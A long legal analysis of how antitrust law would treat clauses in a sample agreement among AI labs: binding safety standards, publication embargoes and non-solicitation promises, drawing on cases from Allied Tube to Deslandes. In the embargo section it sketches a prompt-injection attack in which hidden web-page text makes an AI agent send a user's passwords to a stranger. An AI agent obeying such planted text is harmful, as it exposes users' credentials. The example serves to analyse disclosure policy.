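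The labs could argue that a member that ignores serious findings damages the programme's reputation. That concern is legitimate, but the programme could address it by refusing to let the member advertise the model as tested. They could also argue that no lab will pay for strong safeguards if its rivals can win customers by skipping them. That comes close to the claim that competition itself is dangerous, which the Supreme Court rejected in Professional Engineers.

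The joint research does not need a veto either, because the labs can test each other's models and learn from the results whoever controls release. Clause 4 as drafted would therefore probably not count as ancillary. A narrower version might. If the programme built a safety filter for all three labs to use, it could set conditions for how members install that filter, since this would be a decision about the programme's own product. (An agreement to delay all the members' releases raises further problems, which come up in Buist v. Anthropic.)

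### Hovenkamp's case for standard-setting

Hovenkamp, the treatise author who worried about sham ventures after Dagher, is much more comfortable with standards. *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (Hovenkamp 2026) argues that competitors cannot be trusted to agree on how much innovation there should be, because they would choose the most profitable amount. He also sees problems with legislation, because many interest groups shape it and it cannot keep up with a fast-changing technology. He finds a properly run standards organisation more promising, with or without government members. About 600 private standards organisations already operate in the United States, covering areas such as electrical equipment and building materials.

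Hovenkamp dates the Supreme Court's approval of standard-setting to a 1925 case involving maple flooring manufacturers, although that case mostly concerned their exchange of figures on costs and past sales. But in the 1960s the Court came close to condemning private safety standards automatically. Today courts apply the rule of reason unless the standard is a cover for a cartel. A plaintiff has to prove that the organisation has market power, which is usually easy if it covers a whole industry, and that the standard actually limits competition on price or quality.

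The leading case in Hovenkamp's account is Eliason v. National Sanitation Foundation (1980), which concerned standards for commercial refrigerators. The standards specified in advance what manufacturers had to build, and states could use them when writing their own safety rules. The Sixth Circuit held that a company whose product had failed must show either that the organisation had discriminated between it and its competitors or that the organisation's conduct as a whole was "manifestly anticompetitive and unreasonable". A lab whose model failed a published test would find either hard to prove.

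Hovenkamp also thinks that members of a standards organisation may agree not to deploy a product the organisation has identified as unsafe. This seems to allow some binding conditions, and it is the best support the labs have for clause 4. But Eliason concerned an organisation's refusal to approve a product, which is milder than a promise by competitors to keep one off the market. Hovenkamp's argument also assumes a fair process with reasonable criteria, so binding rules would need at least published limits, assessors who do not work for a competitor, and a way to appeal.

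Antitrust experts surveyed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce differed in emphasis. One thought a standards organisation could deal with safety under existing law, while another warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards" in the name of safety.

### How steel makers captured a safety vote

The best-known example is Allied Tube v. Indian Head (1988). The National Fire Protection Association publishes a model electrical code that many state and local governments adopt as law. Indian Head made plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. In 1980 it proposed that the code approve plastic conduit as well as steel. A panel of specialists supported the proposal, which then needed a majority at the association's annual meeting.

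Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, planned with other steel companies to pack the meeting. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic conduit. Allied's recruits included employees from divisions that sold no electrical products. Organisers directed the new voters with walkie-talkies and hand signals, and the proposal failed 394 to 390. A jury awarded Indian Head $3.8 million in damages, before trebling.

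Allied argued that it was only trying to influence the governments that adopt the code, which antitrust law generally allows. The Supreme Court disagreed, because Allied had acted through a private association whose voters included companies with a financial interest in the result. The Court tolerated private standards because it expected the process to be non-partisan and to benefit competition. Allied had not broken the association's rules, so a lab could not defend itself just by showing that a vote followed the procedure. The association later approved plastic, which Hovenkamp notes is now widely used.

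The organisation can be liable too. In American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel (1982), an executive who sat on the society's boiler committee helped produce an official letter suggesting that a competitor's safety device was dangerous. The executive's company then showed the letter to customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable for what its volunteers did in its name, even though it gained nothing.

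Under clause 4, the competitors already hold every seat, so they would not need to pack a meeting. Any two of the three labs could outvote the third, and all three could approve a rule that keeps out a fourth. An independent majority on the board would prevent both.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body that could face the same choices. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful models before release. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers.

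Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* reports that the White House drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but the effort stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia objected. The White House then told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the labs would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the safety group by the end of the year or early in 2027.

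The tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. As 李 describes the plan, the Authority would:

- support outside testing of models before release
- write rules for reporting safety incidents
- spell out how labs should carry out their existing voluntary commitments
- accredit auditors.

The working group had not decided whether the Authority should run tests itself, or how to divide that work with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Stan (2026) adds in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the plan does not yet specify any enforcement powers. There was no public sign of a launch by early December.

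The missing detail about the Authority's enforcement powers matters most for antitrust. If the Authority only publishes standards and accredits auditors, it would resemble the refrigerator foundation in Eliason, but a power to stop a member from releasing a model would resemble clause 4.

The comparison with FINRA also leaves out government supervision, which affects antitrust liability. Federal law requires most brokers to join FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve most of its rules. Because of this supervision, courts have sometimes exempted the securities industry's self-regulation from antitrust law. They have been less willing to do so where supervision was missing. In Silver v. New York Stock Exchange (1963), the exchange made its members cut off their private telephone lines to two Texas dealers and refused to tell the dealers why. The Commission had no power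 to review the decision, and the Supreme Court held the exchange liable. An Authority without government oversight would be in a similar position. Journal du Net's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google DeepMind travaillent à la création d'un organe* (2026) reported that the project might need a law to avoid competition problems.

Since 2004 the National Cooperative Research and Production Act has given standards bodies some protection. Courts must judge them under the rule of reason, and a plaintiff can recover only actual damages if the body has notified the antitrust agencies. To qualify, a body must be open, balance the interests involved, offer due process and appeals, and work by consensus. The protection covers only the organisation, so the companies that take part could still have to pay treble damages.

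On 29 September President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord that includes independent audits. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The board might eventually supply some of the oversight that the Authority lacks, but a voluntary accord cannot exempt anyone from the Sherman Act. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation whose requirements include risk assessment, testing and auditing. If Congress passed it, the law would bind each lab on those points, and the labs would not need to make agreements with each other about them.

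### Could smaller labs afford the rules?

Critics of the plan worry more about what the three founders might do together to everyone else than about conflict between them. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails and wrote that the dispute "is over who writes them". 李 reports similar fears that the Authority could become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration has used the same argument against the labs' separate request for an antitrust exemption, which it called "moat-digging".

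A rule can do this even if it applies equally to everyone. Suppose certification requires an audit that costs $20 million per model. A lab with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of it on one audit, but a lab with $50 million would spend 40% and might give up on building frontier models.

Antitrust law offers the smaller lab only limited help. The audit costs the same for everyone, so it is not discriminatory on its face, and courts usually defer to experts on how much testing is enough. To satisfy Eliason's other condition, the lab would probably need evidence that the process was unfair or that the requirement had little to do with safety. The best evidence might be a record showing that the founders rejected a $1 million audit that would have found the same flaws. Critics may therefore be right about such a rule's effect even when they would lose in court.

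The plan contains a partial answer. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models would not be part of the first round of assessments, though they could be included later if their models exceeded a capability threshold. Most of the cost would therefore fall at first on the companies that wrote the rules. But a lab below the threshold might still need the certificate if banks and insurers began to ask for it, and the Authority would set the threshold.

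The founders could do more by charging fees in proportion to revenue, publishing free versions of the tests and saving the most expensive audits for the most capable models. They could also give smaller labs and customers seats on the committees that write the standards. Including them would make it harder for the committees to adopt a costly test without a good reason, and would help the Authority qualify for the protection Congress offers.

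## The car makers' smog agreement (1950s–1969): publication embargoes

Under clause 5 of the sample agreement, the labs keep their joint findings unpublished for 90 days or until all three have fixed the flaw. The delay is meant to keep attackers from learning how to get past a model's safeguards, but it also keeps customers from learning about the flaw. In 1969 the federal government accused American car makers of agreeing to restrict publicity about their joint work on smog, and of using the same programme to delay cleaner cars.

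### A shared programme on car exhaust

In the early 1950s scientists recognised that cars were contributing to the smog over Los Angeles, and California officials pressed the industry to act. In response, the car makers signed a cross-licensing agreement in 1955 that let each company use the others' patents on emission controls without paying royalties. They also exchanged technical information about measuring and reducing emissions.

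The companies defended this arrangement in General Motors' *Brief in Opposition to Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1970), which all the main car makers joined. They argued that there was no normal competition to restrain, because a control device made a car more expensive and could affect how the engine ran, but didn't make buyers want the car more. The federal government had encouraged the companies to work together, according to Time's *Autos* (January 1969).

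### What the government challenged

The Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association on 10 January 1969. Fifteen states later made similar charges in the State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970). The car makers said the language of these later suits closely followed the government's.

The states alleged that since at least 1953 the companies had agreed not to compete on emission controls at all. They described three more specific terms:

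- **Installation dates.** The companies would install new devices only on a date they had agreed. In 1961 they allegedly decided to keep one device off cars sold outside California until the 1963 model year, although they could have installed it a year earlier and some were willing to.
- **Publicity.** They would restrict publicity about their research and development.
- **Outsiders' patents.** They would jointly assess patents that other inventors offered them. An inventor who licensed one company would have to offer the rest equally good terms.

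The delayed device fed unburned fuel from the crankcase, the housing at the bottom of the engine, back into the engine. Time put its cost to the buyer at $5 to $10. The companies pointed out that they had installed crankcase controls voluntarily, on 1961 models in California and on 1963 models nationally.

Exchanging measurements and patents could help every company build a better device without requiring them to install it at the same time. The companies' argument about weak demand does not explain the alleged agreement on dates either, because if no company had a reason to go first, they had no need to promise each other to wait.

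A publicity restriction could have protected the agreed dates. From the mid-1960s, federal law required officials to consider technological feasibility when they set emission limits. If one company had announced a working device, officials could have cited it to justify a stricter limit for everyone, and the slowest company would have found it harder to argue that the limit was impossible to meet.

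### The 1969 decree and its 1982 revision

The two sides settled after eight months of negotiation. On 29 October 1969 the court entered a consent decree, an order that the parties negotiate and accept without a trial. The decree's text appears in the State of Washington's *Plaintiffs' Brief in Support of Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1970). The court loosened the terms in its *Modified Final Judgment* (1982).

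| Practice | 1969 decree | 1982 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing basic research and testing methods | Allowed | Allowed |
| Exchanging confidential applied research | Banned for ten years, with a possible extension | Allowed within lawful joint research |
| Agreeing to restrict publicity about research | Banned | No longer banned, but the companies had to send the Justice Department a copy of the agreement |
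| Agreeing on installation dates | Banned | Banned |
| Agreeing not to make individual statements to regulators | Banned | Banned |

The 1969 decree favoured openness in other ways. It did not treat information as confidential once a company had disclosed it to the public, the trade press or an open scientific meeting, so the car makers could share anything they were also willing to publish. They also had to license their existing shared patents royalty-free to anyone who asked. Under Clause 5, by contrast, the labs would share findings with each other before telling everyone else.

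The 1982 revision is more encouraging for the labs because it subjected publicity restrictions to government review instead of forbidding them outright. But the Justice Department had become more lenient about antitrust generally by then, and sending it a copy of a restriction gave the companies no immunity. Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982) records that an earlier attempt to relax the decree failed in 1981, when the court found that the department had skipped the required public procedure.

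### How little the case decided

The settlement did not prove that the car makers had broken the law. In *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n*, the opinion approving the decree, Judge Jesse Curtis noted that a grand jury had investigated for 18 months without charging anyone, and he called the government's theory "novel and unadjudicated". The companies refused to admit liability. Federal law lets private plaintiffs use a judgment the government has won as initial evidence in their own damages claims, but it exempts consent decrees.

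The later litigation did not settle the question. The U.S. Supreme Court affirmed the judgment in 1970 without giving reasons. In 1976 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of suits by 22 states and other plaintiffs, who wanted the companies to fit controls to cars already on the road. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *In Re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976), the plaintiffs conceded that the alleged violation had ended and that the harm they wanted to repair was environmental. The court held that antitrust law did not provide that remedy.

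No court decided whether the publicity restriction violated Section 1. Hovenkamp links to the 1969 opinion when he writes that federal courts have generally not supported naked agreements to restrain innovation. The opinion only weakly supports that claim, because Curtis just approved a settlement. It is better evidence of what the government was prepared to challenge.

The case also shows that a lawsuit can disrupt joint research before anyone proves a violation. The car makers said that once the government had sued, engineers who kept cooperating risked being accused of knowingly breaking the law. A lawyer for General Motors told another judge that the company had settled so its experts could get back to work. That explanation was convenient for a company facing damages claims, but the worry was reasonable, and AI labs would share it.

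### The European decision on diesel emissions

In July 2021, the European Commission found that BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group had broken EU competition law. The companies held frequent technical meetings from June 2009 to October 2014 about removing nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust, according to JURIST's *European Commission imposes €875 million fine on BMW, Volkswagen* (2021). The talks concerned AdBlue, a fluid that a car injects into its exhaust to break these gases down. A car that injects more AdBlue can clean its exhaust better, but it needs a bigger tank or more frequent refills. The companies agreed on tank sizes and how far a car should travel between refills.

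Suppose the agreed tank holds 16 litres and has to last 16,000 kilometres, so a car can use an average of one litre per 1,000 kilometres. To use 1.5 litres per 1,000 kilometres, a company would need a 24-litre tank, or its customers would have to refill after about 10,700 kilometres. A company that kept its promises on both tank size and range could not use that much.

The Commission accepted the companies' technical cooperation on a standard filler neck, fluid quality and shared software for controlling the dose. With a standard filler neck, drivers can refill anywhere, and each company can still build a cleaner car than its rivals. The Commission objected that the companies had the technology to reduce emissions further than the law required but avoided competing on it, as its competition chief, Margrethe Vestager, explained in PYMNTS's *EU fines Volkswagen, BMW $1B for emissions cartel*.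 Meeting the legal limit was therefore no defence.

The European Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million (Euronews' *EU fines German car makers €875 million for colluding* (2021)). Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. All the companies acknowledged their part in it and settled (IAAF's *European Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition* (2021)), whereas the American car makers had admitted nothing.

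The decision does not bind American courts, and no European court tested its reasoning because the companies settled. But leading labs also sell their models in Europe. Daily Sabah (2021) reported that the case extended EU competition law to technical-level talks between companies, so safety researchers could not assume that a meeting attended only by engineers was harmless.

### How long security researchers wait

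Security researchers' standard way of handling the conflict behind clause 5 is coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw in a product tells its maker privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives the maker 90 days. If a fix arrives by then, the team usually waits another 30 days before publishing technical details, so that users can install the fix. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally waits 45 days, and the Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of flaws from researchers, waits 120.

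By this standard, 90 days is ordinary. It may even be generous for a model that runs only on the lab's own servers, since the lab can add a filter for every customer at once without waiting for anyone to install it. Retraining the model to remove the underlying weakness could take longer.

Security researchers also set their own publication deadlines, which usually apply whether or not the maker is ready. Under clause 5, the companies that find the flaws also make the flawed products, so all three may prefer not to publish. A firm deadline would therefore be more important for them than for an independent researcher.

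Some flaws justify a longer wait, especially when they affect several companies. In June 2017 Project Zero warned the chip makers Intel, AMD and Arm about flaws in their processors, later named Meltdown and Spectre, that could let one program read another's secrets. The fixes required changes to processors and operating systems, and the public did not learn of the flaws until January 2018. The largest cloud companies had months to prepare, but some smaller ones found out with everyone else. Intel did not tell the US government's cybersecurity agency beforehand either. The long delay was probably justified, but warning only some companies gave large ones an advantage over their smaller competitors.

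### Delay, veto or silence

Suppose the programme finds that hidden text on a web page can make an AI agent send a user's passwords to a stranger. The attack works in 30% of attempts on lab A's model, 25% on lab B's and 2% on lab C's.

**A 90-day delay** in publishing the attack could protect users while the labs worked on a fix. It would also support the research, because lab A would hesitate to lend an unreleased model to competitors who could announce its worst flaw immediately. A court would probably accept the delay as ancillary.

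But clause 5 as drafted doesn't specify whether publication follows the earlier or the later of its two events. The choice makes a large difference:

| | All three fix the flaw by day 60 | The last lab fixes it on day 200 | One lab never fixes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at the earlier event | Day 60 | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| Publish at the later event | Day 90 | Day 200 | Never |

Under the second reading, any lab could block publication permanently by not fixing its model. It might do so even in good faith, because labs can often make an attack less likely to work without ruling it out. If lab A reduced the attack's success rate from 30% to 3%, the three labs could argue indefinitely about whether it had fixed the flaw. An express veto would let a lab block publication without that argument, and the lab with the most to hide would have the strongest incentive to use it.

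The labs would struggle to show that a veto over publication is reasonably necessary, because security researchers manage with deadlines. The embargo should end when the flaw is fixed or the deadline passes, whichever comes first, and the labs should define a fix by a measured result, such as an attack success rate below 1%. For an unusually difficult flaw, an independent reviewer could grant one extension of fixed length.

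The labs might also promise not to tell customers that one lab's safeguards are better than another's. This term would harm competition most directly. Suppose lab B could spend $10 million to cut its rate from 25% to 2%, and would earn an extra $15 million from customers who knew about the improvement. If it cannot tell them, it may earn almost nothing extra and decide not to spend the money. Customers would then get a less secure model, even though the labs never agreed on how secure their models should be.

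The labs' best precedent is California Dental Association v. FTC (1999). The association restricted its members' advertising about price and quality, and the Supreme Court held that an appeals court had been too quick to condemn the restrictions. Patients can't easily check a dentist's claims, so the restrictions might have prevented misleading advertising. Customers can't easily check claims about AI safety either, and lab C's 2% might only mean that its test was too easy.

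That decision would help the labs defend a rule against misleading claims, but it would give them little help in defending a ban on accurate ones. The labs could require anyone who makes a comparison to publish the test conditions and the number of attempts. If lab C learned lab A's 30% figure by testing an unreleased model, it might still have to keep that figure confidential. But it could publish its own 2%, and it could test lab A's model again once the model was on sale.

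### Exceptions to the embargo

An embargo should leave each lab free to tell government agencies about a finding at any time. Both versions of the smog decree banned agreements that stopped a car maker from making its own statements to regulators. This exception would also keep the embargo from conflicting with reporting laws. California's 2025 law on frontier AI set a 15-day deadline for reporting a critical safety incident. Few test results would count as incidents, but a private contract would not excuse a lab that missed the deadline.

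**Affected users.** A company whose employees use lab A's agent could stop it from reading outside web pages, or require a person to approve each email. To do this, the company needs to know what kind of attack to expect, but not the hidden text itself. The labs could therefore send a short warning within days and withhold the method for the full 90 days. Project Zero began a similar experiment in 2025. Soon after reporting a flaw to the vendor, it publicly announces which product is affected and when the deadline expires, but leaves out the technical details.

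The same attack may work on models from companies outside the programme. If the three labs fix their own products and leave smaller competitors exposed, they gain a commercial advantage from a delay they justified as a safety measure. They could avoid this by giving the details to any affected developer that accepts the same embargo.

The contract should define "joint findings" in clause 5 narrowly, so that the term excludes a lab's independent work. If lab C had found the password attack on its own before the programme did, it should be free to publish whenever it chose. Otherwise a lab would lose control of its earlier work as soon as a partner repeated it. Each lab could keep dated records of its own research to settle disputes over who found something first. A lab could still ask its competitors to delay publishing their independent work, as any company may ask a researcher, but they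 would have no duty to agree.

### The December 2026 cryptography statement

A recent announcement raises the question of whether two labs that both withhold findings have agreed to do so. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. They had restricted access to the findings and were not publishing their methods or the exact timing of their discoveries.

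The two companies must have agreed on the wording of the statement, but that does not show that either promised the other to keep its findings secret. Each had its own reason for secrecy, since the details could help attackers, and both were consulting the US government closely about what to disclose and when. If Anthropic could publish its methods without breaking a promise to OpenAI, there is no embargo between them for Section 1 to cover, so a plaintiff would need evidence of such a promise.

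Even with such evidence, the plaintiff would have trouble proving harm to competition. The weaknesses are in mathematics that companies everywhere rely on, so withholding details of them does not stop customers from comparing Claude with ChatGPT. Anthropic's record also suggests that it was worried about attackers, since in July it published the attacks in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, none of which affected any system in use.

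The government's involvement helps explain the companies' silence but does not exempt them from antitrust law. Officials had encouraged the car makers to cooperate too, but the Justice Department still sued them after concluding that they had used the cooperation to delay cleaner cars. The labs would be safer if they recorded what officials asked each of them to withhold and did not agree to withhold anything more.

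The companies did warn the public and recommend a faster move to the newer standards, but they gave no date for publishing their methods. That would be a poor model for clause 5. Withholding details with no end date may be sensible for a flaw in cryptography, which could take years to replace across the internet, but most flaws in the labs' own models should take much less time to fix. The companies also acknowledged that other laboratories could make similar discoveries, and once someone else has published a method, an embargo on it no longer protects anyone. The labs could therefore end the embargo on any finding as soon as its details become public.

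## Aya v. AMN (2021) and Deslandes v. McDonald's (2023): non-solicitation clauses

Clause 6 of the sample agreement bars each lab from recruiting the researchers its partners lend to the programme, both during the programme and for 12 months afterwards. Labs compete for researchers as well as for customers, and Section 1 covers both kinds of competition. A promise not to recruit can hold down researchers' pay, but it can also make a lab more willing to let its best people work alongside a rival's. Two federal appeals courts have differed on how to tell these effects apart.

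### Silicon Valley's do-not-call lists

In September 2010 the Justice Department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over promises not to cold-call each other's staff, meaning to approach people who had not applied for a job. The department described five agreements, each between two of these companies, that senior executives had made between 2005 and 2007. Apple and Google, for example, each put the other on an internal do-not-call list.

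A ban on cold calls can affect people who would never have changed jobs. Suppose an engineer who earns $150,000 gets a call offering $180,000. The engineer may leave, or may stay for a matching raise, and colleagues doing the same work may then ask for a raise too. Without the call, none of them learns what a competitor would pay.

Several of the companies were partners. The first iPhone used Google's maps, and Apple might reasonably have worried that Google would hire the engineers it met through that work. But the promises had no end date and covered every employee, whatever the person's job, location or product, including an Apple accountant who had never met anyone from Google. The department concluded that the promises were broader than any collaboration needed and treated them as naked restraints.

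The companies settled without admitting liability. The final decree, entered in March 2011 for five years, banned agreements not to recruit each other's staff but made exceptions for promises reasonably necessary to such things as mergers, consulting contracts and legitimate joint projects. A new promise tied to a joint project had to:

- identify the project
- cover only employees expected to be directly involved in it, and identify them with reasonable specificity
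- end on a specific date or event
- be in writing and signed by all the parties.

The decree also left each company free to decide on its own not to recruit from another.

The government did not ask for money, but about 64,000 technical employees did, in a class action against the six companies and Lucasfilm, the film studio. Intuit, Pixar and Lucasfilm settled for $20 million. The other four agreed to pay $324.5 million, but Judge Lucy Koh rejected that amount as too low, and in 2015 she approved $415 million. The total of $435 million came to about $6,800 a worker before legal fees. The workers' expert had estimated their lost pay at about $3 billion, which a court would have trebled if they had won. Because everyone settled, no court decided whether the joint projects could have justified any of the promises.

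### Aya: the agency that shared its surplus work

Travel nurses temporarily fill staffing gaps at hospitals. AMN Healthcare managed this staffing for a growing number of hospitals and could not find enough nurses to meet their demand, so it passed the surplus assignments to other agencies. Aya Healthcare became one of these subcontractors in 2010 and grew to be the largest. Its contract barred it from soliciting AMN's employees.

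Around May 2015, Aya began approaching AMN's recruiters, the staff who find the nurses. AMN suspended Aya from its system in September, and the two companies ended their relationship in December. Aya sued, arguing that the non-solicitation promise was a naked restraint.

The Ninth Circuit ruled for AMN without a trial. In *Aya Healthcare Services v. AMN Healthcare*, Judge Smith (2021) treated the non-solicitation promise as one between competitors because the two agencies competed for recruiters, even though one was the other's subcontractor. Aya accepted that the promise was subordinate to a genuine collaboration, so the only dispute was whether it was reasonably necessary. Smith found that it was, because AMN would probably have been less willing to share work with an agency that was free to recruit its staff, and hospitals would then have had fewer nurses. AMN did not have to prove that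 it would have refused to deal with Aya without the promise.

The Justice Department had filed a brief urging the court to consider at this stage whether a less restrictive promise would have worked, such as one protecting only the recruiters who dealt with Aya. Smith refused because Ninth Circuit precedent leaves that comparison to the rule of reason, and the department had cited no case for moving it. Courts in the Ninth Circuit therefore consider less restrictive alternatives only at step 3 of the rule of reason.

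Aya's expert found higher prices in regions where AMN had at least 30% of sales than in regions where it had under 15%. But the expert's figures included nurses whom AMN had placed directly, without a subcontractor, and the expert did not connect the higher prices with the non-solicitation promise. Aya therefore failed at step 1, and no court compared the promise with a milder one.

Aya's best argument was that the promise had no end date. In Blackburn v. Sweeney (1995), the Seventh Circuit had condemned an agreement between former law partners not to advertise in each other's territory, partly because it would last forever. Smith answered that the lawyers made their agreement after their joint work ended, while AMN and Aya made theirs at the start. Courts judge a restraint by whether it promoted the joint work when the parties adopted it.

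This answer is not very convincing. The clause had no time limit when AMN and Aya signed it, so a judge considering only the circumstances at signing could still have asked why AMN needed protection after the collaboration ended. Bork's approach in Rothery would have allowed the court to treat the part of the restraint that outlasted the collaboration as not ancillary.

### Deslandes: the manager who could not change restaurants

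Leinani Deslandes started at a McDonald's in 2009 at $7 an hour and rose to department manager at $12. Her employer was a franchisee, an independent business that ran the restaurant under the McDonald's name. According to the *Brief for the United States of America and the Federal Trade Commission* (2022), she alleged that a nearby restaurant owned by McDonald's itself wanted to hire her at $13.75 an hour, with a possible rise to $14.75 after 90 days. She needed a release from her employer, which refused.

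Until 2017, McDonald's standard franchise agreement barred franchisees from recruiting or hiring anyone who worked at another McDonald's or had left one in the previous six months. Deslandes and another worker sued under Section 1. The trial judge held that the clause was ancillary because it was part of franchise agreements, which led to more restaurants and more food. He acknowledged that McDonald's had kept signing franchisees after it dropped the clause, which suggested the clause had not been necessary to attract them.

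This left the workers with the rule of reason, and they had not alleged that McDonald's had market power over restaurant workers. Market power would have been hard to prove because there were at least 42 quick-service restaurants within three miles of Deslandes's home and 517 within ten. Her case could continue only if the per se rule applied, which depended on whether the clause was ancillary.

The Seventh Circuit revived the case. Easterbrook (2023), in *Leinani Deslandes v. McDonald's USA LLC*, wrote that an ancillary clause must itself contribute to increasing output, and that being part of a contract that increases output is not enough. He suggested that whether the clause was ancillary might depend on who had paid for the workers' training.

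Suppose a McDonald's franchise spends $1,200 to train a worker and afterwards earns $200 a month more from the worker's labour than it pays in wages. It gets its money back after six months. If another McDonald's hires the worker after two months, the first franchise loses $800 and the second gets a trained worker without paying for the training. Franchises that expect this will train fewer people, so a six-month ban on poaching could benefit both franchises and workers.

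Suppose the worker paid for the training by accepting $200 less a month for the first six months. The franchise has no investment left to protect, and a ban stops the worker from earning the money back at another McDonald's, where the same skills are worth more. The ban increases the franchise's profit without increasing its output, so Easterbrook would not call it ancillary.

The McDonald's clause did not fit the first explanation well. It lasted as long as the job plus six months, so it still covered a worker trained ten years earlier. It also stopped a restaurant in North Dakota from hiring a worker in North Carolina, although most restaurant workers look for jobs near home. McDonald's replied that the restaurants advertised for workers as a system and that some might free ride on the others. Easterbrook asked how the clause's terms addressed that problem.

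He did not decide these questions. He held that ancillarity is a defence, so workers do not have to disprove it in their complaint. Judge Kenneth Ripple agreed, and wrote separately to stress that McDonald's had to prove both parts of the ancillary restraints test. He added that the trial judge might be able to reject the clause for its scope and duration without doing the rest of the economic analysis.

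The Supreme Court declined to hear McDonald's appeal in 2024, and the case went back to the trial court. In January 2026, Law360's *Deslandes v. McDonald's USA, LLC et al* reported that McDonald's had resolved the case, so the court will not rule on the clause's purpose.

### How necessary is "reasonably necessary"?

Courts and enforcers have described the required connection between a restraint and a joint project in at least four ways. To see how these differ, suppose two companies work together for a year and each promises not to recruit the other's project staff for two years afterwards, when one year would have been enough.

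| What the partners must show | Where the wording comes from | Likely result for the two-year promise |
|---|---|---|
| The promise is at least potentially ancillary | Phillips v. Vandygriff (Fifth Circuit, 1983) | Passes |
| It promoted the joint work when adopted | Aya | Passes, since the court leaves one year as an alternative until step 3 |
| It helps the joint work and is not overbroad | Justice Department and FTC in Deslandes | May fail |
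| It is an essential part of the arrangement | Insurance Brokerage (Third Circuit, 2010) | Depends on whether the project needed it |

Smith had a practical reason for the more lenient approach. A court that compares every possible alternative before choosing a standard of review does much of the rule-of-reason analysis and then has to repeat it. But under his approach a plaintiff can argue about alternatives only after proving harm to competition at step 1, which may take years of expert work. Many plaintiffs will fail at that step, as Aya did, and a promise could then last twice as long as necessary without any court considering its length.

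Ripple's suggestion may be the better compromise. A judge can often tell whether a promise covers the wrong people or lasts too long without studying the whole market, and does not have to find the mildest possible wording. In the example, the companies would have to explain the second year, but a judge would not strike down the promise just because 11 months might have worked as well as 12.

### The dispute over who has to prove it

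In its May 2026 comments on new federal guidance, the American Antitrust Institute asked the agencies to treat ancillarity as an affirmative defence, which the partners must prove. It complained that several courts had accepted the defence before the partners had produced any evidence.

This allocation of the burden makes sense because the partners know why they wanted the clause and have the emails, drafts and hiring records that would show it, while a worker who has just lost a job offer has none of these. But it also makes the defence more expensive. Shearman & Sterling's *New Seventh Circuit Decision Brings Increased Risk for No-Hire, Non-Solicitation Clauses* (2023) points out that the court was unwilling to find the McDonald's clauses ancillary on the pleadings alone, so even a company with a good reason may have to exchange documents and witness statements before it can win.

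In its petition to the Supreme Court, McDonald's (2023) argued that requiring "careful economic analysis" to decide whether the per se rule applies defeats the rule's purpose, which is to save courts from a long economic inquiry. If a judge needs that analysis, the company said, the judge should use the rule of reason from the beginning. McDonald's relied on a footnote in Broadcast Music, which Ripple cited to argue instead that courts should keep the defence short and focused.

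McDonald's also wanted courts to presume that a no-hire clause is ancillary when it comes with the purchase of a franchise or the sale of a business. The leading antitrust treatise supports such a presumption for a seller's promise not to compete with the buyer, like the baker's in Mitchel v. Reynolds. That promise is a poor comparison for a hiring ban because the baker agreed to the restriction and received a higher price for it, whereas Deslandes was not a party to the franchise agreement.

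The International Center for Law & Economics (2024) filed a brief supporting McDonald's. It argued that the rule of reason is the default, and that a court can depart from it only after enough experience to know that a type of restraint almost always does harm. It said courts had no such experience with hiring limits inside a franchise. The Justice Department and the FTC described the same clause as an agreement to allocate employees and compared it to an agreement to divide customers, which courts have much experience with. Much of this disagreement is therefore about how narrowly to define the type of restraint.

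The franchise argument would not help AI labs much. The center emphasized in its brief that McDonald's had mainly imposed the clause from above, as a supplier sets terms for its dealers, and that such terms can help one restaurant chain compete with others. The labs in the sample agreement have no common brand or franchisor. They are competitors who promise each other not to recruit, so their relationship is closer to that of AMN and Aya.

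Deslandes also involved a dispute about which benefits can justify a restraint. Judge Easterbrook would not let cheaper or more plentiful food justify lower wages. McDonald's listed the First, Third and Ninth Circuits as courts that consider benefits in a different market from the harm, and the Seventh and D.C. Circuits as courts that do not. It warned that if courts ignored such benefits, nearly every clause about staff would be unlawful, because the harm falls on workers while customers benefit.

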